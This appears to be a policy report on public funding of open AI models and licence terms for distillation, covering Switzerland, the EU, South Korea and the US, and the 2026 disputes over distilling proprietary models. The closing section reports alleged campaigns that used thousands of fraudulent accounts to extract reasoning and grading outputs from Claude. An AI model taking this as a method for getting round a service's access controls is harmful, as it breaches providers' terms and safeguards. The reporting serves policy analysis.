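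Apertus also shows how hard it is to comply fully with such terms. Its team used answers from two Llama models and three Qwen models in the final stage of training. On a plain reading, Meta's terms require the name of a model trained this way to begin with "Llama", which would include Apertus unless Meta agreed otherwise. If a public project that checked the licence of every dataset can end up in this position, less careful developers will too.

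A restriction on student models therefore deters people who download the original model openly, have lawyers and intend to publish what they did, but it does little to stop anyone who collects outputs quietly. BLOOM's restrictions were meant to prevent misuse, so this seems to me to deter the wrong people.

### The argument for share-alike terms

A *share-alike* condition, which programmers call copyleft, would let people distil from a public model for any purpose, but anyone who distributed the student would have to publish it on the same terms. Apache 2.0 and BLOOM's licence have no such condition, so they allow a company to distil from a taxpayer-funded model, improve the student with its own data, keep the weights secret and sell the result back to public agencies.

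Mitchell Baker, who led Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, for more than 25 years, cites Linux as a precedent in *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). She points out that Google built Android on this open-source system and that Amazon and Meta relied on it for their early servers, but the commercial products on top hide it from most users. She writes that a public frontier model would be "only a partial success" if companies wrapped it in as many private layers.

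Contributors to the forum discussion on distillation disagreed about whether share-alike terms for student models fit the open-source principle that a licence must not restrict other software. One compared the terms to the maker of a drawing program claiming rights over every picture customers draw with it. Another replied that the terms are much narrower, because they cover only new models that imitate the original and bind only people who accepted them when downloading it.

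The practical objections are stronger. Share-alike terms for student models are as hard to enforce as BLOOM's restrictions, and they would put off some of the users a government most wants to help. The Apertus team excluded all share-alike data from post-training, so it could not have used a public teacher model's outputs under such terms. A developer with two teachers under different share-alike licences might be unable to obey both. A government that wants improvements to stay open can do more by requiring this in its contract with the developer it pays, because it knows who that developer is and can withhold money or computing time.

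### The European Union's computing competitions

In June 2024, the European Commission chose four winners from 94 applicants to its Large AI Grand Challenge: Lingua Custodia of France, Multiverse Computing of Spain, Textgain of Belgium and Tilde of Latvia. The companies shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours on two European public supercomputers, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. In return, the Commission expected each winner either to release its model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish its research findings.

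This condition guarantees very little to a distiller. A winner could satisfy it by publishing a research paper and keeping the weights private. If it released the weights under a non-commercial licence, a university could distil from the model, but a start-up that wanted to sell the student model could not. The wording is also contradictory, because a licence that forbids commercial use is not open source by the usual definition.

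Tilde chose to grant the public broader rights than the Commission asked for. In September 2025 it published TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights that focuses on European languages, under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use as long as users credit the source.

The Commission has followed this with the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which seeks a much larger model. Loose conditions would harm the public more at that scale, since fewer organisations could afford to build a substitute if the winner withheld the weights. Baker proposes that the EU make the Open Source Initiative's definition the minimum for any AI project that receives public money, and give more funding and computing time to projects that disclose more. Funded projects would then have to release their weights, not just a paper, and allow commercial use. The Commission could settle any remaining doubt about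 distillation by explicitly permitting it, as DeepSeek does.

### Access without lasting institutions

Good licence terms don't ensure that people can use a model. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, observes that a model can have an open licence and remain out of reach for most people, because the data, computers and expertise needed to run it are elsewhere. Baker similarly argues that governments that adopt a finished model from abroad gain its abilities, but not the knowledge that comes from building it or the capacity to maintain it. They have the legal right to develop their own version, but few people who know how. She therefore advises them to have an exit plan, and wants public money to pay for teams, governance and products as well as training.

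The first year of Apertus gives this objection some support. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads, but the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments and just over a hundred derivative versions. Some of these uses are substantial. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with Apertus, and AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages, partly because the training data was public. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus for answering residents' questions but had not yet used it for a client. It found that version 1.5 was better than the first but still too often gave answers the sources did not support. In one test, the search software around the model also fetched an outdated population figure, which improving the model's weights would not have fixed.

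Most of the successful users already had engineers, computers and a clear task. Others need someone to run the model for them, as CSCS now does for Swiss academics. The developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so they learn less from their users than the owner of a proprietary service does. In September 2026 they arranged for Proton, a Swiss company with its own AI assistant, to pass on feedback that its users volunteer, as Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports.

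BigScience was a temporary workshop that wound down after BLOOM's release. Two universities and a national computing centre support Apertus, and version 2.0 is planned for 2027. The project already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public AI computing, and not everyone agrees that it should. If that support ended, Ticino could keep translating with the weights it has, but it would have to find someone else to improve them.

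## South Korea's state-run contest for a national model

South Korea wanted more from its public models than Switzerland wanted from Apertus. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT invited teams to build Korean models that would come close to the world's best, and promised that the results would be open source. It planned to choose up to five teams, give them chips and data, and eliminate the weakest in stages until two remained. By late 2026 the contest had produced several large models, but none matched the leading American or Chinese ones. The government was also planning a separate, far more expensive project to run alongside the contest.

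### What the ministry offered and required

The ministry asked for at least 95% of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months, according to AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*. The target therefore rose whenever a better model came out. Each team would start with 500 GPUs and could receive more than 1,000 if it did well. It could also receive up to 10 billion won (about $7.2 million) a year for joint purchases of data, another 3–5 billion won to build and refine data, and up to 2 billion won a year to match what it spent on researchers from abroad.

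In return, each team had to include university and graduate students, and the models had to be released as open source. AI Matters does not mention a particular licence or explicit permission to distil. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary hearing that start-ups, smaller firms and universities should all be able to use the models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. The ministry also considered openness when it judged the applicants.

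As with the European Commission's Grand Challenge, the term "open source" does not specify what distillation is allowed, so a company that wants to distil from a Korean model still has to read that model's licence.

Fifteen groups applied, and the government set aside 200 billion won (about $144 million) for 2025. On August 4 it chose five teams, listed in Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company; LG AI Research, part of the LG industrial group; SK Telecom, a mobile operator; NC AI, from a video game company; and Upstage, a start-up.

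### What counted as "from scratch"

The ministry announced the first results on January 15, 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points and expert reviews for 35, with ten outside specialists reading each team's technical report and training logs. The other 25 points came from 49 experienced users who tried services built on the models. LG AI Research scored highest, with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7. The ministry had planned to eliminate one team but eliminated two. NC AI missed the benchmark threshold, while Naver Cloud passed it but failed a separate test of originality.

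The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) describes that test. A team had to train the whole model from scratch, using its own architecture, data and training process, though it could use open-source tools. Training had to start from newly initialised weights, normally random numbers, so that everything in the finished weights came from the team's own training. No outside licence could limit Korean control of the model, and the team had to be transparent and obey the licences of any open-source work it used.

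Naver's model, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B, did not meet this last requirement. Its vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the language model can process, came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver acknowledged this but argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was a minor share of the project. Ryu Je-myung, the ministry's second vice minister, agreed that Naver had broken no licence. But in a question-and-answer session published by Digital Today, he faulted Naver for not clearing the weights and retraining the encoder on independently obtained data. Reports differ on whether Naver fine-tuned Alibaba's weights or used them unchanged.

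Naver's explanation did not affect the decision. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), the explanation came after the evaluation had begun, and as far as Ryu knew, the company had not asked beforehand whether it could use the encoder. Naver accepted the ruling and declined to compete for the vacant place.

Upstage and SK Telecom had also faced complaints about originality. Ryu said the complaint against Upstage was about how it had referenced other work, and said only that SK Telecom had drawn "some criticism". He said Naver was the only team whose weights concerned the evaluators. The ministry ruled that both Upstage and SK Telecom had stayed within the standard.

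### Weights, architecture and answers

The rule on architecture was less clear than the ruling on weights. The ministry asked for a self-developed architecture, but Ryu pointed out that every developer, including the frontier companies, builds on the transformer, the published design behind modern language models. A Korean team could evidently adapt a published design too, but the experts would decide how much it had to change before the design counted as the team's own.

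Training on another model's answers is even harder to judge under the contest's rules. A model distilled from Qwen's written answers could start from random weights, so it would pass the test that Naver failed. But the ministry also wanted data that the team had secured independently, and it is doubtful whether a million answers from Qwen would qualify. The result of the licence test would depend on the teacher model. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would probably pass, while Meta's naming rule could count against one distilled from Llama. Apertus, which was post-trained on answers from Qwen and Llama, would have been hard to judge.

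Copied weights are also easier to detect than distillation, because anyone who has both models can compare their weights. To detect distillation, the experts would have to find the other model's answers in the training data or logs. The ministry promised more detailed guidelines on what counts as "from scratch" for the second round, possibly with graded scores instead of a pass or fail.

The strict rule suited the project's purpose, which Ryu said was to give Korean companies experience designing a model from the beginning. A team that adapts a finished Chinese model misses much of that experience. But the rule also discouraged distillation from foreign models, one of the cheapest ways to improve a model. Without a foreign teacher model, a Korean team has to pay for trial and error that DeepSeek's student models didn't need.

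Because contestants must publish their models, a Korean start-up or a Chinese company could fine-tune the national model or, if the licence allows, distil from it, without training from scratch as the contestants must. The two rules are compatible if the government wants a few companies to learn how to build large models and everyone else to benefit from their work, but they conflict if it mainly wants the best possible model for Korean users, because contestants give up help that their foreign rivals can use.

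After leaving the contest, Naver announced that it would base its next HyperCLOVA X models on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from the American chip company Nvidia, and add its own data and training expertise. The ministry still chose Naver Cloud's group over SK Telecom's in September 2026 to develop a cybersecurity model with public computing resources. Money Today (2026) reports that this model is also to be released as open source.

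### The second round and Motif's objection

Motif Technologies, a start-up, took the vacant place after an additional selection, which was also controversial. *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* (최, 2026) reports that a parliamentary audit in October 2026 revealed that five of the eight reviewers who made that selection had sat on earlier panels, and three of them had helped judge the round that removed Naver and NC AI.

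The ministry announced the second-round results on August 18, 2026, and eliminated Motif. It withheld the teams' total scores until August 27, when it released them after Motif objected. The totals in the table below come from Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*. The index is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

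| Team | Model | Index score | Ministry's total, out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 | Advanced |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 | Advanced |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 | Eliminated |

The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports Motif's complaint that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the ministry's scoring, as it would if each index point were worth a quarter of a point. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG overall, so it must have lost about seven points to LG on the other Korean benchmarks, the expert reviews and the user tests. Motif also asked whether the users had known which company's model they were testing.

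The ministry answered that the contest was about practical use as well as performance. It had raised the weight of usability in the expert reviews from 10 points to 15, and said the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance. It had also looked into claims that some models were tuned to the benchmarks. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* that Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

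Rewarding usability is reasonable if ministries and companies will use the models directly, but usability matters less for a teacher model. A developer who wants to distil a model needs correct answers and good reasoning, and may not care whether it already powers a popular service. Upstage, for example, earned credit for putting its model into the web portal Daum, which does not make the model's answers better training data. The ministry stopped supporting the model that, judged only by index scores, was the best teacher of the four.

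### How close the models came

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The three models that advanced scored 10 to 16 points lower. Ryu said the gap between the Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since January. The improvement looks smaller over a longer period, because Upstage's Solar Pro 2 already ranked twelfth on the same index in July 2025, before the government had chosen any teams. It scored 58, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests, so the scores can't be compared and the rankings can be compared only roughly.

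The government's statements suggest the Korean models also trailed the leading open-weight ones. Bae told the National Assembly in October 2026 that the aim was to bring them closer to the open-weight models used worldwide, a much more modest goal than 95% of the frontier. In August he had said that developers still found the models not good enough for immediate use in industry and research. A developer choosing a teacher model purely for general ability would therefore probably pick a Chinese one. The Korean models may be better teachers for Korean-language work, in which the ministry rated SK Telecom's performance as top-tier.

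The models have also become very large. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion weights, up from 519 billion in the previous version, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026). Many of the start-ups and universities that Bae wanted to help could not afford to run a model that large themselves. They would need a hosted service or a smaller model distilled from it, so clear permission to distil matters more to them than being able to download the full model.

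### A larger project with different terms

The remaining three teams are now in the third round. Each has about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which cost around 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team to rent for six months. The ministry plans to adjust the criteria as the technology changes, which 서 (2026) calls a moving target in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*. The ministry first planned to name two finalists by the end of 2026, but Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that it now expects to name them in February 2027.

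By then the government will be about to start a second project, to build a frontier model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. It intends to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. Participating companies must match the investment. The two finalists of the existing contest will each keep 1,000 GPUs through 2027 and can either join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries.

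Officials attribute the change to the speed of recent progress, especially after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, disagreed. He wrote in a post that American and Chinese models were already improving when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The original target supports his point, because the ministry had tied it to the newest models and so must have expected the target to move.

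Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both projects, because he expects companies and public agencies to prefer the frontier model once it exists. Bae replies that many industries need cheaper, faster and more specialised models. Distillation could serve both purposes, with the frontier model as the teacher and the industry models as students, provided the companies involved have permission.

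That permission is less certain in the new project. The government plans to buy shares, possibly in a company created for the purpose, so that the public can receive part of the returns. A shareholder usually earns more when a company sells access to its model than when it gives the weights away. The terms Nam reports include no duty to publish, although the ministry has yet to settle the project's structure. Unless the ministry adds such a duty, Korea's most expensive public model could be harder to learn from than the cheaper ones the government has already funded.

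## Proposals for publicly funded open models in the United States

The US federal government helps pay for one family of fully open models and supplies data and expertise for another, both intended mainly for scientists, but it has no contest like South Korea's. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, investors and policy writers proposed much larger programmes, costing from about $100 million to $10 billion a year. A bill on open models is also before Congress, but the duties its sponsor describes do not include funding such models.

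### The argument for public money

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and the supplier can't exclude people who don't pay. Published weights fit this description well. Markets tend to supply too few public goods, because the supplier bears the whole cost and can charge only some of the people who benefit.

Suppose a model costs $200 million to train, and 500 organisations would each gain $1 million from it after paying to run it. The total gain is $500 million, so the model is worth building. A company that keeps the weights might recover its costs by selling access, but hospitals that can't send records to an outside service would get nothing. If the company publishes the weights, all 500 can benefit. But rival hosts can then run the same model without having paid to train it. Competition pushes the price down towards the cost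 of running the model, so the company may never recover its $200 million.

The venture capital firm Foundation Capital describes the same problem from an investor's perspective in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. It says that the host of a published model profits from running it and whoever builds on the model profits from the product, while the developer gains only goodwill. Chinese developers give up less by publishing because they earn much less from API sales at home and have trouble selling to Western companies.

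*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) concludes that open-source AI needs public funding and public institutions. The paper points out that a company such as Meta can stop releasing models or tighten its licence at any time. The licence changes at Meta, Google and Moonshot support this point, although some gave distillers more freedom.

However, many companies make money when models are free. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and cloud companies rent out the computers to run them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter available from Microsoft (2026), argues that open weights increase competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as among model developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter, and Fortune (2026) names Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity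 among the signers. Some of these companies also publish models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Naver chose as its new foundation.

Capable open-weight models can exist without public money, but companies that publish them to sell something else will choose terms that suit that business. Amazon's licence for Ergo, for example, restricts large rival hosts and leaves distillation unclear. Public money can buy a more dependable supply of models and clearer permission to distil them. It doesn't guarantee either, since BigScience wound down after one large model and South Korea may attach weaker publication terms to its next project.

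Tan and colleagues also argue against expecting open-source developers to catch up without help. In late May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and 29,000 for OLMo 2 7B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They infer from these figures that the strongest and most popular open models still come from rich companies. Most users evidently didn't choose a model for its openness, so a publicly funded model with excellent terms but mediocre performance might attract few of them.

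Tan and colleagues next argue that weights are useless to anyone who can't run them. They compare open models to a free library so large that visitors need to hire a guide, and they want public money to pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. This part of their case is weaker because computing time is not a public good. A GPU hour used by one person is unavailable to anyone else, and hosts can charge for it. Tan and colleagues reply that commercial hosts can withdraw a model or change their terms, but customers of an open-weight model can move to another host. They also acknowledge that Meta and other companies would benefit if the government paid to run open models.

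Public hosting makes more sense for researchers who need to inspect or change a model's internal values, which few commercial services allow. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already gives them this access to open-weight models.

### The Allen Institute award

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), based in Seattle, leads the main existing programme, in which four universities are also taking part. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, committed $75 million to the programme, and Nvidia committed another $77 million. According to NSF, the programme will create fully open models trained on scientific data and literature, because powerful models have become too expensive for university laboratories to build. Peddie writes in *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* that the programme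 runs for five years and that Ai2 will release the models with their complete weights and training data.

Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page lists the results so far. Olmo 3, a family of language models, came out in November 2025 with a record of every training stage. Molmo 2, released the next month, interprets images and video, and its 8-billion-weight version beat the original 72B Molmo on several important tests. In March 2026 Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a 7B language model with a new design. In some cases it needed about half as much training data as earlier models.

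These releases are weak evidence of what the award can fund. Olmo 3 appeared three months after the announcement, so Ai2 must have begun much of the work earlier. The project's new computing cluster, built from Nvidia's B300 systems, started operating in May 2026, after all the releases described above.

Ai2 has continued to focus on models that researchers can afford to study. Its *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Amazon's Ergo has about 400 times as many weights as the largest. Olmicro can help a university investigate how models learn, but it is far too small to teach a student model frontier skills.

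Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that publicly funded research is more valuable when others can see the experiments behind the final model. It estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. A company that keeps this work secret leaves its rivals to repeat it. Publishing the weights alone would share the final model but not the lessons from the experiments. A distillation right has the same limitation, because a developer can train a student model to imitate the teacher's answers without learning which training methods failed.

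### The Energy Department's scientific model

The Department of Energy began its Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). The first model, Genesis-Science-1, comes from a partnership with Arcee AI, an American developer of open-weight models. The public contribution is largely data and expertise. National laboratories will supply scientific data, design tests and check the results. Arcee will secure the computing and train the model, according to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (Arcee AI, 2026).

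Arcee promises to publish the weights and a technical report, but neither announcement names a licence or mentions distillation. Universities and companies can also offer data, and each contributor proposes its own terms of use. If one contributor forbade commercial use, a start-up might not know whether it could distil from the finished model. The department could prevent this uncertainty by accepting only data whose terms allow anyone to train on the model's outputs.

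The department could also contribute computing time. It is working with Argonne National Laboratory, Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle on Solstice, a planned system with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. A tenth of that system would give an open-model project 10,000 GPUs, ten times as many as each finalist in South Korea's contest has. Its direct funding has been more modest. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the department announced $320 million for a range of scientific AI projects, mostly at national laboratories.

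### Larger proposals

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who worked on Olmo at Ai2, launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in 2025. His plan would cost about $100 million a year. The ATOM Project argues that open models at the frontier require concentrated money and talent, which favours one well-funded laboratory over many small grants. It also calls for developers to share their training methods so other researchers can build on them.

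Foundation Capital suggests spending $10 billion a year for five years on ten projects run by groups of universities. The $50 billion total is roughly what Congress committed to the semiconductor industry in the CHIPS and Science Act. Each project would receive $1 billion a year, which Foundation Capital considers too little to compete at the absolute frontier but enough for models that most businesses could use and adapt. It wants to fund students and computers together, because students need computers to train large models and buying computers alone wouldn't produce expertise. The firm has a financial interest in the plan, since it invests in start-ups that would make more money if models were cheaper.

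*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes an *advance market commitment* worth tens of billions of dollars. The government would publish targets for performance and safety, then pay any American developer whose open-weight model met them. It would not pay for failed attempts or own shares in the developers. Some open-weight developers report difficulty raising money, and a promised payment could persuade investors to fund them. Developers would still need enough private money to finish the model first, so the plan would suit established companies better than universities.

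The Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University, made a less specific request in September 2026. Its statement calls for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" to speed up the development of open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026). The Open Source Initiative, which helped write the statement, mentions no budget or performance target in its summary.

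### What each sum could buy

South Korea's recent costs allow a rough estimate. Renting 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for six months costs about $30 million there, or nearly $7 per GPU for each hour. At that price, and with nothing set aside for staff or data, the different budgets would rent:

| Budget | Money per year | B200 GPUs for the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's award, averaged over five years | $30 million | about 500 |
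| ATOM Project | $100 million | about 1,700 |
| One of Foundation Capital's ten projects | $1 billion | about 17,000 |
| All ten projects together | $10 billion | about 170,000 |

Large American buyers with long contracts may pay less, so they could get more GPUs than this. But most of the computing would not go into the final model. If exploration took 82%, as in Ai2's estimate, $100 million would leave at most $18 million for the final training run, only 50% more than the estimated $12 million for the main run of Apertus 70B.

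Ai2's award can therefore pay for small and medium-sized research models but not for a competitor to the leading ones. With $100 million a year, a good laboratory might match the models from South Korea's second round. The best of these, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. The comparison is loose because the Korean companies also had their own staff and money. A model at that level could teach small student models useful skills, but it would trail the best Chinese open-weight models from the start. At late-2026 prices, Lambert's budget looks too small for his aim of leading in open models.

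With $1 billion a year, each of Foundation Capital's projects could try to match the leading Chinese open-weight models. South Korea has the same goal for a planned project in which the government would invest $3.5 billion and companies would have to match that amount. Each American project would receive $5 billion over five years, which is more than the Korean government's share but less than the combined total. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. The gap could be wider in other skills.

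If the government split $10 billion a year among ten universities, each would get $1 billion a year, which is more than the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to develop. But a frontier company must keep training new models and pay for specialists whom its rivals also want to hire. A single project with the full $10 billion a year could plausibly try to reach the frontier. With ten projects, some would repeat one another's expensive experiments. The government could instead fund one or two large teacher models and let the other universities distil from them. This would probably produce stronger models for the same money, although fewer students would learn to train a large model from scratch.

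### H.R. 10152, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced H.R. 10152 on August 27, 2026. A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it five days later, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists it as still in committee. The full committee, the House and the Senate would all have to act on it before it could go to the president. If they don't finish before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and a member would have to reintroduce it.

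According to the sponsor's announcement, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would have the Department of Commerce identify what keeps people from using American open models, work with companies and start-ups to remove those barriers, and develop policies to help American developers compete. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including censorship, threats to personal data and help with chemical or biological weapons. It would then publish a comparison of the adoption, cost, capabilities and performance of foreign and American models.

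None of these duties includes paying anyone to train a model or requiring a company to publish one. The comparison could still help developers choose a teacher model, especially if it covered licences, but the announcement does not list them as something to compare.

Under the bill, a model qualifies for support if Americans developed it and make it available. The definition excludes models from certain foreign countries and from organisations those countries control. As described, eligibility depends on who developed the model, not on which teacher models were used to train it. Inkling would probably qualify because an American company trained it, even though its teacher model, Kimi K2.5, is Chinese. Kimi would not qualify, even if an American company hosted it.

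### Would people have permission to distil?

None of the American plans explicitly gives everyone the right to distil from the models it would support. In most of them, permission would depend on a licence that has not yet been chosen.

| Programme or proposal | What it would pay for | Permission to distil |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's award | Fully open scientific models | By licence; Molmo 2 has a permissive one |
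| Genesis-Science-1 | Data and tests for an open-weight model | Not mentioned; no licence announced |
| ATOM Project | A leading open-model laboratory | Would depend on the licence |
| Foundation Capital | Ten university projects | Would depend on the licence |
| Hedlin | Finished models that meet set targets | Not among the proposed targets |
| Open Forum for AI | No specified programme | Not mentioned |
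| H.R. 10152 | Policy work and public comparisons | Not mentioned |

Foundation Capital comes close to asking for distillation rights. It complains that American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a start-up can often learn more easily from a model built in Beijing than from one built in San Francisco. But it does not propose a particular licence for the models it wants the government to fund. Hedlin separately suggests that proprietary developers sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers, but these deals would not give the public any rights. The government could easily add public distillation rights to Hedlin's commitment by refusing to pay until the developer gave everyone permission to distil.

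### Cost, competition and political control

Whether $50 billion is too much depends partly on what companies would publish anyway. If Nvidia, Amazon and Thinking Machines keep releasing models as capable as a public one would be, the government would mostly be buying better licence terms. It could do that more cheaply by paying an existing developer to publish a model with an explicit distillation right. If those companies stopped publishing their best models, a public programme would be worth much more. The government could reduce this uncertainty by starting with one project and adding others if companies released fewer models.

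A free public model could also take customers from private open-weight developers and discourage investment in them. So far the government has mostly worked with these companies. Arcee is building Genesis-Science-1, and Reflection AI, which wants to be the leading American developer of open-weight models, will supply models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Nvidia contributed slightly more to Ai2 than NSF did, so public funding does not seem to have deterred private funding in that case. A distillation right would also help smaller developers by letting them use the public model as a teacher. Competition for staff is harder to avoid. Foundation Capital calls talent the biggest gap in American open-model development, and ten new laboratories would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

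Tan and colleagues take seriously the objection that public projects are slow and that powerful groups can take control of them. They reply that public institutions helped create GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, and that organisations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, show that a public AI institution could resist capture and reward good work. These examples show that governments can manage difficult technical projects, but language models differ from them in answering political questions, such as those about elections. A government that funds a model might press its developers to favour certain answers, or threaten to end the funding if they refuse.

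Multi-year agreements and payment for predefined results would make such pressure harder to apply. Ai2's practice of publishing training data and intermediate versions would also help outsiders detect it. Anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model to remove a bias after noticing it, but models already distilled from it could have the same bias.

A public model could also be out of date by the time it appears. Ai2 waited nine months for its new computers, and South Korea had to plan a second project before finishing its first. Foundation Capital replies that a model slightly behind the frontier is good enough for most work. Chinese companies already publish such models, so an American public model that was no better would have to attract users in other ways, such as by disclosing its training data or guaranteeing permission to distil.

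## The 2026 dispute over distilling proprietary models

Most commercial AI services, unlike DeepSeek's, forbid customers from training competing models on the models' answers. By spring 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all reported large distillation campaigns against their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had named Chinese developers. The US government sided with the companies, and Congress began to consider sanctions.

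Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers may therefore break one rule about who can use the model and another about what users can do with it. These breaches have different legal consequences.

### Anthropic's allegations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web.

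| Accused company | Exchanges alleged | Anthropic's stated grounds for blaming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request data and technical indicators; timing matched its published product plans |

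The companies allegedly collected more than finished answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind completed answers and grade work against a marking scheme, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

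Anthropic said it had high confidence in these findings and that other companies had seen the same activity in some cases. It published totals and the kinds of evidence it used, but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the counts or the links to each company. The totals also don't measure how much Claude's answers improved any particular model. DeepSeek trained its R1 student models on 800,000 examples, so several million exchanges would be enough for a large round of fine-tuning. But DeepSeek's alleged total was under 1% of the 16 million.

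Sokhansanj (2026) suggests in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been close to ordinary industry practice, even though DeepSeek's models are among China's best. He cites Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

In a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba had used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, about 1.7 times as many exchanges as in the three earlier campaigns combined.

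### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The memorandum set policy but announced no sanctions. He acknowledged that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

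Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

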